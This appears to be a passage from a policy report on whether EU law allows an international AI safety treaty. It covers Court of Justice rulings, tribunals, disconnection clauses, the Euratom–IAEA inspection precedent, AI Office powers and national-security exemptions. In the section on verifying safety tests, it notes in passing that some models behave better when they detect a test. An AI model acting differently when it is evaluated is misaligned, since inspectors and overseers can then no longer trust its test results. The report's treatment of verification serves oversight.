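In *Komstroy* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice extended its earlier ruling to the Energy Charter Treaty, which had some 50 parties, including the EU at the time. An investor from one EU country cannot use the treaty to take another EU country to arbitration. The case was between a Ukrainian company and Moldova, and was referred by a court in Paris. Arbitrators outside the EU's court system do not consider themselves bound by these rulings. Many have continued to hear such cases, and investors who won awards against Spain have asked courts in the United States and Australia to enforce them.

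Lawyers disagreed about what *Achmea* meant for treaties with non-EU countries. Gatti cites an article in which Christina Eckes argued that member states would violate EU law if they continued ratifying the trade agreement with Canada. Belgium had already asked the Court about that agreement's investment tribunal in September 2017. The Court approved the tribunal in Opinion 1/17, according to its press release, *The mechanism for the resolution of disputes between investors and States* (2019).

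The tribunal will apply only the agreement itself and international law. If it needs to know what an EU rule means, it must treat the meaning as a fact and follow the reading that EU courts and authorities already give. Diritti Comparati's *Beyond Selfishness* calls the result "a non-interpretation". The difference from interpretation is small, since a tribunal that finds no existing reading will have to produce one, but it matters legally because nobody in the EU, including its courts and authorities, has to follow the tribunal's reading. The EU also decides whether a Canadian investor must sue the EU or a member state, so the tribunal never rules on how they divide their powers.

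The Court also set a condition more plainly than before: a tribunal may not call into question the level of protection that the EU has chosen democratically for public interests such as safety, health and fundamental rights. The Canada agreement passed because its text denies the tribunal that power. Agence Europe's *CJEU's opinion on CETA sets in stone protection of European standards* reports that Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, treated this as a general rule, and describes the agreement's compatibility with EU law as conditional.

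### Seven versions of clause 6

Clause 6 of the example agreement creates a tribunal that can issue binding rulings and order a government to halt a training run. Whether the Court of Justice would accept the tribunal depends on details the clause leaves open. The Court has never ruled on an AI tribunal, so the answers below are predictions based on its case law.

| Version of clause 6 | Would it probably pass? | Closest case |
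|---|---|---|
| The United States or China sues the EU or a member state | Yes, if the EU chooses the defendant | Opinion 1/17 |
| One EU member sues another | No, if the dispute concerns EU law | MOX Plant |
| A foreign company claims compensation | Yes, with the Canada agreement's safeguards | Opinion 1/17 |
| A company from one EU member sues another EU member | No | *Achmea* and *Komstroy* |
| The tribunal replaces EU and national courts in appeals against safety decisions | No | Opinion 1/09, on the patent court |
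| A technical body gives binding readings of terms copied from the AI Act | No, if it can outvote the EU | Opinions 1/91 and 1/00 |
| The tribunal orders a halt to a training run | Yes, if the order addresses a government and not the company | None |

**Disputes with outside countries.** The EU has long accepted binding rulings in disputes with other governments, including those of World Trade Organization panels since 1995. In 1998 it lost a WTO case about its ban on hormone-treated beef, but it kept the ban and put up with American trade sanctions. The tribunal's legality is therefore a smaller worry for Washington than whether the EU would comply. A clash with the EU's chosen level of protection is also less likely under the example agreement than under a trade agreement, because most complaints would accuse the EU of regulating too little, while trade complaints usually accuse it of regulating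 too much. The EU would have agreed to the treaty's minimum when it joined.

An AI treaty might let Poland take Germany to a tribunal for failing to register a training run. The EU's Court of Justice would probably reject the treaty unless it expressly excluded disputes between EU members, as the Court demanded in 2014 for the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights. The law of the sea convention has no express exclusion, but its Article 282 gives precedence to any other binding procedure that the disputing states have accepted. In 2006 the Court considered this enough to protect its jurisdiction. Negotiators could not safely rely on such general wording today.

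Excluding cases between EU member states from the treaty's dispute settlement would do little harm to the other parties. The United States could still bring the same complaint against Germany, and Poland could sue Germany at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which can act fairly quickly. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland there over an open-cast coal mine at Turów, near their border. Less than three months later the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop digging. Poland refused, and the Court fined it €500,000 a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, about a year after the suit began, which is long enough for a developer to finish a training run.

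**Claims by companies.** If Germany blocked an American developer's model in breach of the treaty, the developer could probably seek compensation from a treaty tribunal. The treaty would have to protect the EU's safety choices, as the Canada agreement does, and small companies would have to be able to afford claims. The Court approved the Canada agreement only because the Commission and the Council had promised to make its tribunals accessible to small companies. Mistral, a French developer, would have to use the German courts, because a tribunal hearing its claim against Germany would be doing what the Court banned in *Achmea*. The Court saw no unlawful discrimination in a similar difference in treatment between Canadian and European investors, because it did not consider their situations comparable.

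Besides compensation claims, advocates of uniform safety tests might want a single expert tribunal to hear every appeal against a failed test, so that a model could not pass in Paris and fail in Seoul. In Europe the tests would operate through the AI Act, so the tribunal would take cases about EU law away from the courts that now hear them, which was the main fault of the 2009 patent court. Some of those cases would challenge Commission decisions, which only EU judges may annul.

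A treaty would probably borrow some terms from the EU's AI Act, because the Act already defines "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk". Technical experts would then have to settle unclear cases, such as whether a company that retrains another developer's model has made a new one. If a treaty body could decide such cases by majority vote, the EU might have to accept a meaning that its own courts had rejected.

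In theory the EU could avoid a conflict over a shared term by giving it one meaning under the treaty and another under the AI Act, since the Court of Justice held in Opinion 1/91 that identically worded provisions can be interpreted differently. Keeping two meanings would be much harder if the EU implemented the treaty only through the Act, as it does with the AI Convention. Commission officials would then have one definition to apply, and the treaty body would in effect decide what the Act means.

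Two designs avoid this. Under the aviation agreement, the committee generally decided by unanimity, so the Community could not lose a vote on the meaning of its own rules. Under the AI Convention, the parties' conference may suggest interpretations, which parties should consider in good faith but which do not bind anyone, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Both designs have drawbacks for safety, because a body that needs unanimity can be slow and a developer's lawyers can ignore non-binding interpretations.

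Numerical thresholds would cause less trouble than definitions. If the treaty body lowered the registration threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, it would be changing the treaty, not interpreting the AI Act. The EU already takes part in similar decisions, such as when the parties to the Stockholm Convention add chemicals to its lists, and then changes its own rules if necessary. A treaty could therefore let a majority update its thresholds but require consensus to change its definitions.

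An order to halt a training run would go further than the powers of the tribunal in the Canada agreement. That tribunal can award money or, if the defendant agrees, the return of property, but it cannot annul a law or order a government to change one. These limits made it easier to accept. The law of the sea offers some support for a power to halt training. Its convention allows judges to issue binding temporary orders in urgent cases, and the Community joined it in 1998 without the Court of Justice objecting to that power. In the Sellafield dispute, the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg ordered Ireland and Britain in December 2001 to cooperate and exchange information while they waited for the arbitration.

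The Court of Justice would probably accept a treaty clause that allowed orders to the EU or a member state, because officials would carry out each order through their own decision, which the company could challenge in court. It would probably reject a clause that let orders bind the company directly, because no EU judge could review them. The EU would also have to give someone the power to carry out the orders. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market, but the Act does not clearly empower anyone to stop a training run in a laboratory.

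### When a treaty body lists companies or people

An AI agreement might also punish individuals and companies. A treaty body could list chip smugglers, or developers who had hidden a training run, and require every party to freeze the assets of those listed and deny them hardware. The EU has enforced similar lists for the UN Security Council, and one of them led to the EU's best-known conflict with international law.

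In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets through a regulation, without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. Kadi sued, and in 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that it had almost no power to review a regulation that only carried out a binding UN decision. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It held that EU judges must check every EU measure against fundamental rights, even when a UN decision leaves the EU no choice about adopting it, because an international agreement cannot override the constitutional principles of the founding treaties. It annulled the regulation for Kadi and Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden, but gave the EU up to three months to correct the fault.

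In the Kadi case, the EU's Court of Justice claimed to review only the EU regulation that froze Kadi's money, not the Security Council decision behind it. This made little practical difference to the member states. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, their duties to the UN prevail over their other treaty obligations, so if the EU had unfrozen the money, they could have broken the Charter by obeying EU law. An AI treaty would not have the Charter's special rank, so EU judges would have even less reason to defer to lists made under it.

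A Dutch chip distributor on such a list could therefore ask the EU courts to annul the EU measure against it. The judges would want reasons and some supporting evidence. Much of that evidence would probably come from intelligence services, and the United States might refuse to disclose how it had traced a shipment. The EU's lower court can rely on secret evidence in narrow circumstances, but only if a government is willing to give it to the judges.

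The threat to the treaty is smaller than the principle suggests, because annulment takes a long time. After the 2008 judgment the Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. He sued again, and the Court of Justice gave its final ruling in his favour only in July 2013, nine months after the UN had removed him from the list. His assets had been frozen for about 11 years. This was indefensible, since nobody had produced adequate evidence against him, but it means that litigation would rarely unfreeze a real smuggler's assets in time to matter. Kadi's case also helped prompt the Security Council to create an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the list. EU judges would be much less likely to obstruct an AI treaty that gave reasons for each listing and offered an independent review from the start.

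### Disconnection clauses

Even without courts or lists, an AI treaty that overlapped with EU law would raise the question of which rules apply. Suppose the treaty required governments to tell one another about a dangerous AI incident within a day, while EU law gave the company responsible up to 15 days to report it. Two deadlines would then apply to the same incident in France or Spain.

Since the late 1980s, many Council of Europe treaties have dealt with overlap with EU law through a disconnection clause, under which EU members apply EU rules instead of the treaty's in dealings among themselves. Under Article 27(2) of the AI Convention, parties that are EU members must, "in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters within the convention's scope. They must still respect the convention's object and purpose, and it continues to apply in full between them and other parties.

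According to the Council of Europe, the drafters meant the clause's phrase "European Union rules" to include court decisions, so a future judgment from Luxembourg could change what applies between EU members without any amendment to the convention. The explanatory report says the clause "permits" members to apply EU law, but the convention itself uses "shall", which requires them to do so. Only the convention is binding on the parties, although the report can help to interpret it.

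At present the main part of the clause applies to no one. It covers parties that are members of the EU, but no member state may join while the EU alone is a party, and the EU is not a member of itself. The wording suits a mixed agreement, which was still possible when the negotiators settled the text. The clause would become useful if the EU failed to get its 27 votes and then, on a proposal from the Commission, empowered the member states to join alongside it.

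Article 27(2) also covers other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". The explanatory report connects this with participation in the EU's internal market. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have signed the convention and follow much EU legislation through the European Economic Area. Once they ratify, they would apply EU rules to one another on any AI matter where those rules bind them. It is less clear which rules would govern their relations with the EU itself. Those could count as mutual relations between parties that follow the same rules, but the report also says that the convention applies in full between the EU and other parties.

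Governments outside the EU have reason to dislike these clauses, because they ratify a text whose meaning inside the EU depends on rules they did not negotiate and cannot change. The usual defence is that EU law would bind the members anyway, so without a clause they would have to break one set of rules or the other. Article 27(1) also gives every party a more general version of this freedom, letting any two parties keep applying an existing agreement on AI as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose.

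Disconnection works best for obligations that two countries owe each other. Clause 3 of the example agreement would require licences for trade in advanced chips between parties. EU law lets most goods with both civilian and military uses move between member states without a licence, and a disconnection clause could preserve this. The United States might then ask whether chips it had licensed for the Netherlands could be sent on to Hungary without further checks, and the EU would need a convincing answer.

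The idea of mutual relations makes little sense for clauses 1 and 2. If France lets a company train a dangerous model without registering it, Germany and Japan face the same danger. France cannot owe Japan registration at 10^24 FLOP and owe Germany registration only at 10^25 for the same training run. If the clause on mutual relations kept the treaty's full application towards non-EU parties, as Article 27(2) does, France would have to follow the stricter rule for everybody. If it did not, the EU would have an exemption from the treaty's central obligation, which the United States and China would be right to refuse.

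### A treaty that works only through EU law

The EU also puts its own rules first through the decision by which the Council of the European Union concluded the AI Convention. Under Article 3 of that decision, the EU must implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The decision is internal to the EU, so the other parties never negotiated it. The Spanish parliament, for example, should therefore not pass its own law to carry out the convention. The convention would take effect in Spain only through EU legislation, most of which already existed when the EU ratified.

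The convention therefore changes nothing in the EU on many points. Its parties must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the AI Act already requires this of chatbots. They must let people complain to an authority, and the Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. They must assess whether some uses need a ban, and the Act already bans several, including certain kinds of social scoring.

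The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on categories of use that it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no fixed categories, and its duties on remedies cover any system that can significantly affect human rights. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the negotiators reduced the level of protection as the talks went on, but she argues that the lack of categories does not necessarily make the obligations weaker. A system outside the Act's list could in principle trigger the convention. According to the explanatory report, however, each party decides for itself what counts as a significant effect, so the EU can answer that its list already reflects its judgement.

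The convention would also be hard to enforce against the EU. Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose. A person in Spain could not easily rely on the convention in court either, because most of its provisions require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures and do not give individuals precise rights. The EU's main new duty would be to report to the conference on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years of becoming a party and again in later reports.

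The best reply to this criticism is that the EU already meets the convention's requirements and often exceeds them, as Article 22 allows. The European Commission presents the AI Act as a standard for the world. On this view, the convention matters mostly for countries that have no such law, and the EU's ratification encourages them to join. The convention could therefore be worth having even if it changes nothing in the EU, provided it requires large changes in countries with weaker rules.

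The reply is persuasive for the AI Convention as long as EU law stays strict. Once in force, the convention could in principle stop the EU from weakening its rules too far, because the EU's international agreements rank above its ordinary legislation. But the convention's wording is too general to be much of a barrier. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems, and the convention would hardly have prevented this even if it had been in force.

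The reply fails for the example agreement because the AI Act does not meet the agreement's terms. The Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without a regulator's approval, whereas clause 2 would require a government to block any model that failed its tests. If the Council approved the agreement with the same rule of exclusive implementation, the EU would have to amend the Act or pass a new law before it could comply. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Denmark could not pass its own law in the meantime, even if every party in its parliament supported one, because the Council's decision would leave the matter to EU legislation.

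## International inspectors inside a bloc: Euratom and nuclear safeguards

Clause 4 of the example agreement would send international inspectors into data centres where EU officials already enforce the AI Act. European governments have dealt with a similar overlap at their nuclear plants. In 1958 the six founders of the European Economic Community also created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which is legally separate from the EU but shares its Commission and Court of Justice. Euratom's inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from its declared use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in July 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. An agreement that let both inspectorates work in the same plants took effect more than eight years later.

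### Why the two inspectorates clashed

Around 1970 Euratom had about 60 people to oversee some 360 installations, according to *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* (1973), an article in a German law journal. The Soviet Union would not accept Euratom's checks as a substitute for the IAEA's. Bunn (2006), who negotiated for the United States in the talks, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that Moscow insisted on IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy refused, partly because some of those inspectors could be Soviet nationals.

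Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty was also an obstacle. If a member's draft agreement would impede the application of the treaty, the member may not conclude it until it has satisfied the Commission's objections or complied with a ruling of the Court of Justice. The German article describes two unwelcome outcomes. If IAEA inspections were added to Euratom's, operators would bear the cost of double checks and might lose business to foreign competitors. If they replaced Euratom's, they would destroy an organisation already in crisis.

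The five members without nuclear weapons (Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) asked the Commission for its opinion. It advised them to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not to ratify it until an agreement with the IAEA guaranteed that Euratom's system would survive. Commentators in the Eastern bloc denounced this condition as a loophole for making nuclear weapons. West Germany followed the advice when it signed on 28 November 1969, announcing in a note that it would postpone ratification until the Commission and the IAEA had reached agreement. The note is reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), a page from an association of lawyers who oppose nuclear weapons.

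The delay gave the five bargaining power. In 1970 and 1971 the IAEA's members were drafting the model for all inspection agreements under the treaty, and Bunn thinks the threat not to ratify helped the Euratom countries shape it. Under the model, each state runs its own nuclear accounting system, and the IAEA mostly verifies that system. An agreement with Euratom could then follow the same pattern.

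### "Individually or together with other States"

The idea behind the settlement came from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its deputy director compared Euratom's inspectors to a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's to outside auditors, who would check the bookkeepers' work from time to time. The Euratom governments could not agree on this, and the United States submitted a draft treaty with no inspection article.

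Bunn and his Soviet counterparts then worked on the problem informally in Geneva, although neither side had authority to change its position. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, suggested that states should be able to accept IAEA inspection "either individually or together with other states". According to a history in the US State Department's files, Moscow would not name Euratom in the treaty but understood that Euratom could make an agreement on its members' behalf. To get their governments to accept the draft, the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet proposal and the Soviet diplomats reported it to Moscow as an American one. The phrase became part of Article III(4) of the treaty.

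The negotiators also dropped what critics called the guillotine clause, which would have put states under IAEA inspection automatically if they failed to reach an agreement in time. The final text only set a timetable, under which an inspection agreement should enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks.

France then held up the talks. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Euratom inspected its civil plants, and the French government argued that the IAEA would gain influence over France too by checking Euratom's work. Tsuzaki (2014), in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion*, found that France demanded exemption from Euratom inspections before it would let the talks begin. West Germany resisted because it feared the exemption would harm European integration, then gave in because a quarrel with France seemed even more harmful to integration.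 The Council gave the Commission its mandate in September 1971. An AI treaty could raise the same objection if some EU members stayed out of it while the EU's inspectors reported to an international body.

### How the 1973 agreement divides the work

The talks with the IAEA began in November 1971 and produced a text by July 1972, according to *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation by Fischer, an IAEA official. The parties signed it on 5 April 1973. By then Denmark and Ireland had joined Euratom, bringing its non-nuclear members to seven. The IAEA published the agreement as INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973).

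Under the agreement, Euratom collects reports from plant operators, keeps central accounts of nuclear material and sends the IAEA a report of changes every month. The IAEA must verify Euratom's findings, including by making "independent measurements and observations". Its inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections, where they normally observe. They may carry out their own checks if the two bodies have agreed on them in advance, or if an unforeseen need is essential and urgent. Euratom sends the IAEA reports on the inspections they do not attend.

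Fischer describes the result as a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling over Euratom's "fatter" one. If Euratom takes many samples from a plant, the IAEA can judge the accuracy of the whole set by testing duplicates of a few, provided those few are chosen at random.

The agreement also limits how much the IAEA may inspect. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days (days of work by one inspector), where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or the number it processes in a year, whichever is larger. The maximum is never less than 450 inspector-days. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium would receive at most 600 inspector-days a year, and one with four times as much would receive at most 1,200. The agreed figure for each plant can be lower because it takes account of Euratom's own work, but the lower figure applies only as long as Euratom does that work.

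Several other terms would matter for AI:

- Euratom may object to any inspector whom the IAEA proposes. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the IAEA's governing board can take the matter up.
- Euratom can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where IAEA staff may examine it.
- If the board adds a substance to the list of nuclear materials, the change applies in these countries only once Euratom and the member states accept it.
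- Five arbitrators can settle disputes, but they cannot review a finding by the board that it is unable to rule out diversion. The board can also demand urgent action while a dispute continues.

The member states and Euratom choose their two arbitrators together, so the panel hears disputes between the European side and the IAEA, not disputes between members. This would help a similar clause in an AI agreement pass the Court of Justice's autonomy test.

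The five original members deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975. The agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977, according to the IAEA's *Texto del acuerdo concertado entre Bélgica, Dinamarca, Irlanda, Italia* (1977).

The arrangement between the IAEA and Euratom worked, but it was wasteful. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries in 1990. Euratom probably took at least as many, although one set would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems. In April 1992 they agreed on a New Partnership Approach, with shared equipment and laboratories and the rule "one job, one person". At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's effort fell from 450 inspector-days a year to 65. Across the Euratom countries it fell from about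 3,000 to about 1,200, although the closure of two large plants accounts for part of the drop.

In this partnership, the IAEA and Euratom share the work of inspection. But Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told his board that the IAEA must have access to all necessary information and reach its own conclusions, and that it could not delegate its task to Euratom.

### Ruling 1/78 on nuclear security

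While the inspection agreement was taking effect, IAEA members were drafting a convention to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Belgium asked the Court of Justice whether Euratom's members could join it without Euratom. Ruling 1/78, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), held that they could not, because the convention touched on Euratom's powers over nuclear material. Euratom could not join alone either, because its members remained responsible for prosecuting and extraditing thieves. Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, told the UK Parliament (1979) that the Commission's exact role still had to be settled.

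The Court added that the European side did not have to tell other parties exactly how it divided its powers, only that they were divided. The division could change over time. This makes joining easier for the EU, but it adds to the doubt about who is responsible for a breach of a mixed agreement. An AI treaty that required developers to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft would probably raise the same question, because it would combine EU product rules with national policing.

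The convention entered into force in 1987 without Euratom, which joined with its members in 1991. By 2007 it had 128 states and Euratom as parties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007).

### Could inspectors rely on the AI Office?

The nearest equivalent to Euratom's inspectorate is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its main enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to check whether the developer complies when the developer's documents do not show this. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual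 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or breaking the rules.

The AI Office's powers are narrower than Euratom's. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places, data and people that they need to check. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models give no express right to enter a data centre, and most of those rules do not apply to unreleased models. The Office has only four months' experience with its powers, whereas Euratom had been inspecting plants for more than a decade when it began talks with the IAEA.

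A weaker objection is that the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry, so the United States might doubt its strictness. But Euratom was founded to help the nuclear industry grow, and the IAEA still accepted it as a partner. Under their 1973 agreement, the intensity of IAEA inspection depends partly on how independent plant operators are of Euratom's system. An AI treaty could apply the same test.

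The table sets out how the two bodies might divide the work under the example agreement.

| Fact to establish | What the AI Office could do | What the international body should check itself |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has declared all its chips | Keep the register, if a new EU law required one | Counts at randomly chosen sites, compared with chip makers' sales records |
| A training run used the declared computing power | Examine the developer's records, for released models | Readings from monitoring devices on some of the machines |
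| The model passed its safety tests | Run or supervise the tests | Repeats of randomly chosen tests |
| The model on sale is the one that passed | Keep a digital fingerprint of the tested file | Comparison with the file in use |
| No data centre is missing from the register | Little at present | Satellite images, electricity use and reports from employees |

Inspectors can detect false results by repeating only some of the tests. Suppose the AI Office reported the results of 200 tests, ten of them falsely. An international team that repeated 20 tests at random would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten. Repeating 40 would raise the chance to about nine in ten. Real AI tests are harder to check this way, because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and some models behave better when they detect a test.

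The AI Office would also need permission to share what it learned. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, but it does not mention international organisations. A treaty could add that permission. It could also adopt the rule on sensitive designs, so that inspectors would read source code on the AI Office's premises and take no copies away.

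Published proposals for verifying AI agreements would involve international inspectors more directly. Scher and colleagues, for example, want continuing physical access to the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools.

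The nuclear precedent could make such equipment easier for the EU to accept. Under the 1992 partnership, Euratom staff can install and remove sealed surveillance units fitted with devices that show where the units have been, and the two inspectorates review the recordings together in Luxembourg. AI Office staff could likewise attach monitoring devices that the international body had built and sealed. An international team would still need to visit some sites that the AI Office had not chosen.

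Other parties would then ask for equal treatment. Japan, which ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, obtained terms similar to Euratom's. If the EU could present its own inspectors' findings, China would want the same for a Chinese regulator. The EU could fairly reply that its officials come from 27 countries that watch one another, whereas a national regulator answers to a single government. The United States and the Soviet Union never had to settle this point for themselves in the 1960s, because the treaty did not require states with nuclear weapons to accept inspection, but the example agreement would subject every party to inspection.

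### Plutonium can go missing, but a copied model does not

Nuclear inspection relies on comparing the amount of material a plant should hold according to its books with the amount inspectors find there. Inspectors ask about the difference, which they call material unaccounted for. The result is never exact. According to *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie*, somebody could secretly remove 15 kilograms of plutonium from a stock of 5,000 kilograms of fissile material within two months if the measurement error were 5 per cent, but would need three years if it were 1 per cent. The method used at the time had an error of about 2 per cent.

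The material accounting used in nuclear safeguards would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The copy can run in another country within hours, on hardware that the inspectors have never seen.

Advocates of AI verification therefore propose tracking chips, much as nuclear inspectors track nuclear material. Two German experts, Gupta and Häfele, argued in 1967 that inspectors could hardly recognise a weapons factory and should instead track the flow of fissile material. Chips are also scarce physical objects that inspectors can count. But counting chips gives less assurance than weighing plutonium, because a bomb-maker must take plutonium out of the declared plant, while a company can do a forbidden training run without moving any chips. Inspectors would have to know at all times what the chips were being used for.

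Better algorithms weaken the method further because they reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. The nuclear list therefore hardly changes, so the EU's veto over new items has done little harm. A similar veto over AI thresholds would be much more damaging.

Nuclear inspections also did not reach beyond what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where the IAEA had been inspecting the declared sites. The IAEA then drafted an additional protocol that gave it wider access to information and locations. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed theirs in 1998, and it entered into force in 2004, after all of them had completed their own procedures. An AI treaty would need such powers from the start, because its inspectors would otherwise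 be unable to find undeclared data centres.

### What took so long

Negotiating with the IAEA took only eight months of the period from 1968 to 1977. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, the Euratom countries took more than a year to agree on a negotiating mandate. After signing the inspection agreement, they took nearly four years to complete their national procedures. A separate agreement on IAEA inspections in Britain also moved slowly. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) shows that the parties concluded it in 1976 and that it entered into force in August 1978, after which the Council still had to approve the detailed arrangements.

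The delay to the 1973 agreement did little damage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only 40 ratifications besides those of its three sponsors, so it entered into force without the five states, and Euratom went on inspecting their plants in the meantime. Europe has no inspectorate for AI training runs that could fill in during a similar delay.

Negotiators could shorten the wait by drafting the EU's inspection agreement alongside the main treaty, so that European governments would have less reason to delay ratification. They could also copy Article 40 of the 1973 agreement, which let the IAEA begin inspecting listed material as soon as the agreement entered into force, even if the two sides had not finished the detailed arrangements.

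## National security and military AI: what the EU cannot promise

Euratom's inspectors check France's civil nuclear plants but not its warheads. Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty excludes from their authority material that a government is specially processing for defence, or has processed and then stored at a military site. The Commission sued the United Kingdom for withholding data on the radioactive waste from Jason, a dismantled navy reactor at Greenwich. The Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that the treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all.

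The EU can make rules for companies that sell AI models in Europe, but mostly not for the armies and intelligence services that use them. Military and intelligence uses worry security planners most.

### How far Article 4(2) reaches

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments added this sentence in the Lisbon Treaty. Article 346 TFEU also lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

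But a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking security. British law once let ministers order telephone and internet companies to hand over bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence services. When the campaign group Privacy International challenged this, the British government argued that EU privacy law did not apply because of Article 4(2). The Court of Justice disagreed in October 2020, because the companies themselves were handling the data. If the agencies had collected it without placing any duty on the companies, the EU's rules on electronic privacy would not have applied. The Court also reads Article 346 narrowly, and a government has to show that the exemption is necessary. In 2009 the Court ruled against Finland and several other countries that had imported military equipment without paying customs duties and had refused to give the Commission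 the relevant figures.

On this reasoning, the EU could probably keep regulating an AI developer whose customers include a defence ministry, but it could not regulate what the ministry does with the model.

### The exclusion in the AI Act

The Commission's original bill of 2021 excluded only AI for military purposes. According to Hoxtell, member states argued that Article 4(2) required all security, intelligence and defence uses to stay outside the Act, and the final text followed them. The exclusion covers systems supplied or operated exclusively for such uses, whatever the type of organisation, so a targeting system that a private contractor builds for the Spanish army falls outside the Act.

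The Act's preamble also justifies the military exclusion on the ground that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law has rules on armed conflict, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but no treaty deals specifically with AI in weapons. EU law therefore leaves this subject to rules that governments have yet to write.

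The Act's military exemption covers only AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the preamble, a system sold for both defence and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the Act does not apply when the armed forces use it for their own purposes. A military system comes under the Act once the police start using it.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models, because it mentions AI systems but not the models inside them. A developer that trained a model solely for a defence ministry would probably still be exempt. It could argue that it never placed the model on the market, and the Act states that it does not affect member states' powers over national security.

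### What the Americans wanted from the AI Convention

American officials wanted the AI Convention to cover national security. According to Hoxtell, who draws on interviews with people involved, they reasoned that governments from all over the world might one day want to join. If the treaty bound security agencies, a country that disregards human rights, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on its own agencies. The officials also thought that a treaty meant to set worldwide norms would be weaker if democracies used security as a reason to exempt themselves.

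The Commission could not agree to bring national security into the convention because its mandate did not allow it. Before it received that mandate, while the member states were still arguing about the AI Act, it was unsure what it could say on the subject. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position. Under the final text, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence falls outside it altogether. Civil society groups warned that governments could use the exemption to cover abuses. They did obtain the wording about respect for international law and democratic institutions, which Portugal later used to support its claim that the EU could not join alone.

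Despite Article 4(2), the member states could have accepted duties for their own security services in a mixed agreement. All 27 had seats and votes on the drafting committee, but most seem not to have wanted such duties. The legal limit had a narrower effect. The Commission did most of the bargaining for Europe, and it had no power to offer a concession on security in exchange for an American concession on private companies. That exchange might have failed anyway, because the American position on companies reflected what Congress had authorised.

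There is also a serious argument for the exclusion. Governments outside the EU wanted it too, and the Council of Europe's own statute has kept national defence out of its work since 1949. Hoxtell concludes that exempting national security will probably make the treaty less effective, but that such compromises also made it accessible to more countries. The second claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many of the present signatories would have refused to sign a stricter text. The American proposal was partly meant to keep some countries out, so the US government would not have seen a smaller membership as a failure.

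The exemption matters less in Europe than it might elsewhere, because security services there still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The United States, Canada and Japan are not subject to any comparable court.

### Silence in the treaty's meetings

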